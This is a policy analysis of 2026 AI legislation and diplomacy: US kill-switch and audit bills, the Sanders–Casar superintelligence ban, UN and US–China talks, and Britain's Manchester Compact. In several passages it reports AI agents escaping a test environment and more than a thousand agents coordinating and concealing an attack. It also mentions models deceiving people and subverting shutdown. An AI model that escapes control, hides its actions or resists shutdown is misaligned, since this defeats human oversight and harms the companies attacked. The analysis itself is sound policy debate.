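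The secretary still couldn't use this power to stop the industry, because the secretary must find that a particular developer's work on a particular model presents the risk. Hesse failed to meet a requirement much like this one at Biblis.

The bill would also have dealt better with the July incident. It requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no exception for testing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. By contrast, Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws. What the public learned therefore depended on what the companies chose to disclose. An emergency order under the bill would have been harder to justify, since the government would have had to show a risk of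 mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

### The arguments over a federal kill switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on Lawfare in October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that kill switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The texts of the two House bills partly support this objection.

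The two bills name different officials. The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such action only by expressly referring to that procedure, which the Kill Switch Act does not do. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could challenge a homeland security order on this ground. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence. The exclusivity rule would usefully limit improvised orders like the one in June, although officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the risk of foreign espionage.

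The effects of a shutdown are harder to determine in advance. Other companies build AI models into their products, so an order against one developer could interrupt services run by companies that have done nothing wrong. The Kill Switch Act accounts for this mainly by directing officials to consider backups and critical infrastructure when they write the rules.

The Kill Switch Act probably makes an order too easy to justify, since deleting a failing test could arguably be enough. The FRONTIER Act probably makes it too hard, since an AI system that attacked several companies might not meet its standard.

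Foreign customers may also object. Politico noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A law with that name would make their job harder, though a published procedure might reassure foreign governments more than June's secret and sudden restrictions did.

Lieu responds to worries about government power by saying that officials need "clear authority and process", which is persuasive given what they did without it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast, arguing that developers who can control their systems will win more customers. That is a good argument for requiring companies to have a shutdown mechanism, but it has little bearing on whether the government should be able to use it against their wishes. Connor Leahy of ControlAI,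 a group that campaigns against superintelligence, supports the bill as a first step and says it leaves the risk of human extinction for later laws.

### The window from July to December

Further incidents kept attention on the subject over the summer. On 6 August, in CNBC's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said that continuing hacks by AI agents made the bill more urgent, and he made the case again on 14 August in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the audit bill in September. But in early September, LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still showed no action since it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced.

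The Senate was no quicker. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). By mid-September, the Senate had a safety bill from Hawley and a bill from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and the Republican John Kennedy was about to introduce a kill-switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the three to advance.

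On 16 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". Kennedy still tried to pass his bill through the Senate's fastest procedure, which works only if no senator objects. According to *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026), Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the bill. The House then left for a seven-week campaign break.

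The public was still concerned about AI. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Other polls found even more support for regulation, but they came from organisations with a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute found that 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Just before the election, the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for the Kill Switch Act, reported that 81 percent wanted candidates who support AI safety (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Voters can agree with such statements without giving them much weight when they vote.

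The Democrats won both chambers. On 9 November, Lieu argued that Congress could pass his bill before the new members arrived in January. On 18 November, House Democrats made him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post. At the end of November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. If Congress does not pass it by early January, it will expire and Lieu will have to reintroduce it.

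### What slowed the bills and what kept them alive

The bills lost most of the autumn to the elections, but their supporters had already split over state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports. The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years, and the House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, opposed it within hours of its release.

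Lieu accepts national rules in principle but wants states to be free to exceed them. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws, which might bring the two sides together. Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed and that Lieu was drafting his own audit bill. The two parties' leading drafters of AI safety legislation had therefore spent months on competing texts. Several ready-made proposals are less useful if their drafters have not agreed beforehand which one to support.

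The Kill Switch Act was also ready only in the sense that its text had been written. It was ten days old when Lieu introduced it. Kingdon thought proposals needed years of discussion, which much of the PATRIOT Act had received. Proposals for audits had circulated somewhat longer, in Illinois and then in the June draft, but the emergency orders attached to them were new.

By the standard of the virus research accidents of 2014, the incident was a promising prompt for government action, because the company admitted it within days and nobody seriously disputed the cause. In 2014, though, the government could respond by withholding its own funding. It does not fund most frontier AI development, so a lasting power to stop a model needs an act of Congress, which a single committee or senator can delay for a long time.

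Attention lasted longer than it does after most American mass shootings, but the July incident was only part of the reason. Giella describes a series of technology outages in November that increased worry about AI and cyberattacks, although the Trump administration said they were unconnected. Each new event gave journalists and politicians a reason to return to the subject, so it is impossible to tell how long interest in a single incident would have lasted.

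The slower kind of window may still be open. If legislators stay interested for 18 months, they have until January 2028, and Lieu will soon help set the House agenda. But Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Kill Switch Act and the audit proposal each have a Republican co-sponsor, but their chances next year depend heavily on whether more Republicans support them. In the meantime, their sponsors have time to rewrite clauses that the July incident showed to be faulty.

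## The bill to ban superintelligence and the diplomacy of autumn 2026

The two House bills of July 2026 would let officials stop one AI model at a time. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and stop work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department issued safety rules. The same day, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards, and the American delegate opposed any new system of global governance.

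Sanders and Casar had announced the bill on 3 September, citing the Hugging Face attack, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not yet released the full text. It appeared nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The sponsors could build on the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders had proposed in March. That bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The September bill applies the same idea to the AI systems themselves.

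### What the bill contains

The bill would ban building or deploying any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power.

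The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. That is ten times the limit on new training in MIRI's draft treaty and a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 10,000 H100 chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while 16 chips would take about 50 years. The pause would therefore affect companies with large data centres but not most universities or small firms. Casar stressed that it would not stop all AI, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

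After the pause, a company would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced systems. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company.

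### Whether the ban covers existing systems

The definition changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary accompanying the first announcement, defined superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This first wording would have banned systems that only equalled people. The leading models, which wrote most of their makers' code, arguably met the definition already. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning.

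The later wording is better because it requires a system to beat people in most domains, but the result still depends on which people and which domains. Suppose testers give a model 100 mental tasks, and it beats an average adult at 80 of them, a typical professional in each field at 55, and the best professional at 20. The model is superintelligence by the first two comparisons but not by the third. A prosecutor and a company's lawyers would argue about which people and tasks to use for the comparison.

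It is also unclear how the definition would apply to groups of AI agents. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, coordinating with one another and hiding what they were doing. A group like that can accomplish much more than any one of its members, so a court would have to decide whether a thousand cooperating copies of a model are one system.

The second definition resembles Article II of MIRI's draft treaty, published ten months earlier, though this does not prove that the sponsors borrowed it. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets either definition. MIRI's draft relies instead on its computing limits, but the Sanders–Casar bill uses its computing threshold only for the temporary pause. After the pause, enforcing the permanent ban would depend on whatever tests the new department could devise.

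The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could matter more for today's models. It includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. AI systems have deceived people in many tests, and OpenAI's agents did so in July. If having even one of these characteristics makes a system illegal, the ban probably covers most leading models as soon as it takes effect. If it only leads to closer inspection, the clause is sensible and would give the department something it can measure.

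The sponsors' summary suggests a middle course: the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. But developers do not know how to reliably remove deception from a model. The department would have to decide what to do with a useful model that still occasionally deceived people after its developer had tried every method it knew.

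Vagueness carries a legal risk too, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. A judge could throw out the whole ban, which should worry even those supporters of a halt who don't mind an unclear line because the threat of prison would keep companies well away from it. The sponsors could reduce that risk by having the department publish a list of tests and passing scores, and by making it a crime only to build a system that exceeds those scores.

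### How the pause would end

The September bill's pause has no end date. According to Stan, it would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Officials could therefore end it without another vote in Congress. The moratorium in Sanders's March bill would be harder to end because it would last until a new law "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

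The department would first need money, which Congress normally provides in separate bills each year. The sponsors' summary sets no deadline for the rules and no alternative if the department never opens. A minority in the Senate could therefore prolong the pause by blocking the department's budget, even if most members of Congress wanted the pause to end. The condition that the department be "fully staffed" is also strange, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies.

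Such delays can last for years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but Republican senators who wanted to weaken it refused to confirm any director, and the Senate did not approve one until July 2013. If senators treated the first secretary of artificial intelligence the same way, a pause that its sponsors call temporary could easily last three years.

A president who disliked the pause would have the opposite incentive, and could quickly staff the department with people who shared his views and have them issue a few undemanding rules. AI companies would lobby Congress to fund the department as fast as possible. The summary says the rules should "ensure safe and secure development", so opponents could challenge weak ones in court, but judges usually give agencies considerable freedom on technical questions. The pause might therefore be very long or very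 short, depending on who controlled the White House and the Senate rather than on how dangerous AI was.

Using an existing department would avoid some of this. An earlier Senate bill, described in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sanders and Casar could let that department, or the Commerce Department's testing centre, review models until the new one was ready. They could also put the first few years of funding in their bill.

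A long pause would become less effective over time because its threshold is a fixed amount of computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after about two years a company could stay just below 10²⁵ FLOP and build what takes 10²⁶ today. If it falls twentyfold a year, that would take about nine months. The permanent ban would still apply to such a system, but only if somebody could show that the system met one of the definitions.

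### Support for the bill and the objection about rivals

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", which is more cautious than the bill's permanent ban. In practice the two may not differ much, since any later Congress could repeal the ban.

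The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for the AI Kill Switch Act, praised the effort without endorsing the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The group wants both emergency powers and an agreement with China, so its response suggests that the bill went too far even for some people who worry about superintelligence.

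Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement because they worried that Chinese developers would keep working and overtake American ones. Casar replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it does not address the concern about China.

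Supporters have better answers to the objection that competitors would catch up. Trump told the UN that week that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot". If he was right, it could pause briefly and keep its lead. Chinese companies also learn from American models, partly by training on the models' answers, so a pause in the United States would probably slow them somewhat. And the sponsors want export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. A three-year pause would still be risky, because the best Chinese open models are only some months behind. The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that drags on because nobody has funded the department.

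The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, and the new department would work on this with the State Department. But Congress cannot make a president negotiate in earnest. The clause also gives part of the job to the new department, which might not open for years, although the State Department could begin the next day.

The Associated Press report in Fortune said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill had not become law by early December and, like the Kill Switch Act, will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, will then be in the majority and can reintroduce it, but he would face the same veto threat.

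### Requests and refusals at the Security Council

France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Altman also wanted international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing those reports.

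Neither list includes a halt or any limit on training. Both are closer to the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents. Both men said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, but both companies had released new models in the week or so since their leaders first called for "pacing the frontier". PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. That suspicion is fair, although a company trying only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask the Security Council for more of it.

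Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the idea, saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The American position predated the July incident, which did not visibly change what the United States would accept at the UN. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes American opposition at a Security Council debate in September 2025. Kratsios rejected global governance again at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that a State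 Department official repeated the refusal in June but saw "potential benefits" in working with allies on some security threats.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not ask for a halt either. He warned against dividing the world into technological camps and urged countries to promote open-source models. That policy would be hard to combine with a halt, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. It would also make other limits harder to enforce, even if Washington had been willing to negotiate them that day.

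### The Trump–Xi talks

Xi made a state visit to Washington that week. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

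This was much less than Sanders or Khanna wanted, but it resembled one of Altman's requests. Within days of rejecting a new global structure, the Trump administration had agreed to cooperate in a small way with its main rival. It apparently objects more to international bodies than to agreements in general, which favours a draft like MIRI's, where the two governments keep most of the control.

The dialogue's name is misleading. Trump had said that week that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. An American official who mentions a superintelligence agreement may therefore mean one about ordinary AI, so negotiators who want to ban superintelligence in the usual sense will have to define the term in the text.

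The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

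In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the commitment. It was narrow and nobody could verify it, but other governments could quote it. With the Shenzhen guardrails, neither country can easily accuse the other of breaking a promise, because outsiders do not know what the promise was. Private understandings sometimes lead to real agreements, and leaders may speak more freely when they do not have to defend each word at home. As of early December, though, no published text committed either country to limiting AI development.

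### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to try again in 2027, when it will lead the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) describes a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

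Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. The compact's four subjects would help governments notice this, but none of them would limit development. A duty to disclose that a system has begun improving itself is useful only if somebody can then stop it.

The G20 normally works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so the United States could weaken the compact or refuse to join. Britain has won support for a non-binding text before, when it persuaded both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. That declaration acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no specific requirements. The compact will improve on it if it specifies who must report which incidents and who carries out the independent checks.

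Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September, and a British bill also sought to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Waiting could weaken Britain's position. The countries that pressed for a worldwide ban on CFC sprays in the 1980s had mostly banned them at home first, so they could show that a ban was possible.

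### What the negotiators had to work with

| Needed for a halt | Available in autumn 2026 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| A text | MIRI's fifteen draft articles | A government willing to propose them, and the technical annexes |
| A place to negotiate | The US–China dialogue, the UN's Global Dialogue, the G20 | Instructions to draft limits on AI development |
| Verification | Satellites, spies, and location software on some chips | Inspectors with a right of entry, and trusted ways to tell training from ordinary use |
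| Political will | Appeals from company heads and some legislators | The consent of the American and Chinese leaders |

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had met for the first time in Geneva in July, days before the Hugging Face attack. Governments use it to discuss safety, the needs of developing countries and how national rules fit together. It has no equivalent of the IAEA's reactor specialists and treaty lawyers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the two countries were already moving apart on AI governance before the autumn.

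A finished treaty would probably have changed little at the September and November meetings, since neither president was asking for a halt. Shorter texts might have been more useful, such as rules for the new incident channel on what each government reports, how soon, and to whom. Specialists could draft these in a few weeks. The July attack, in which American agents broke into an American company's systems during a test, would be a good case to try a draft on. The two governments would have to decide whether Washington should tell Beijing about such an attack.
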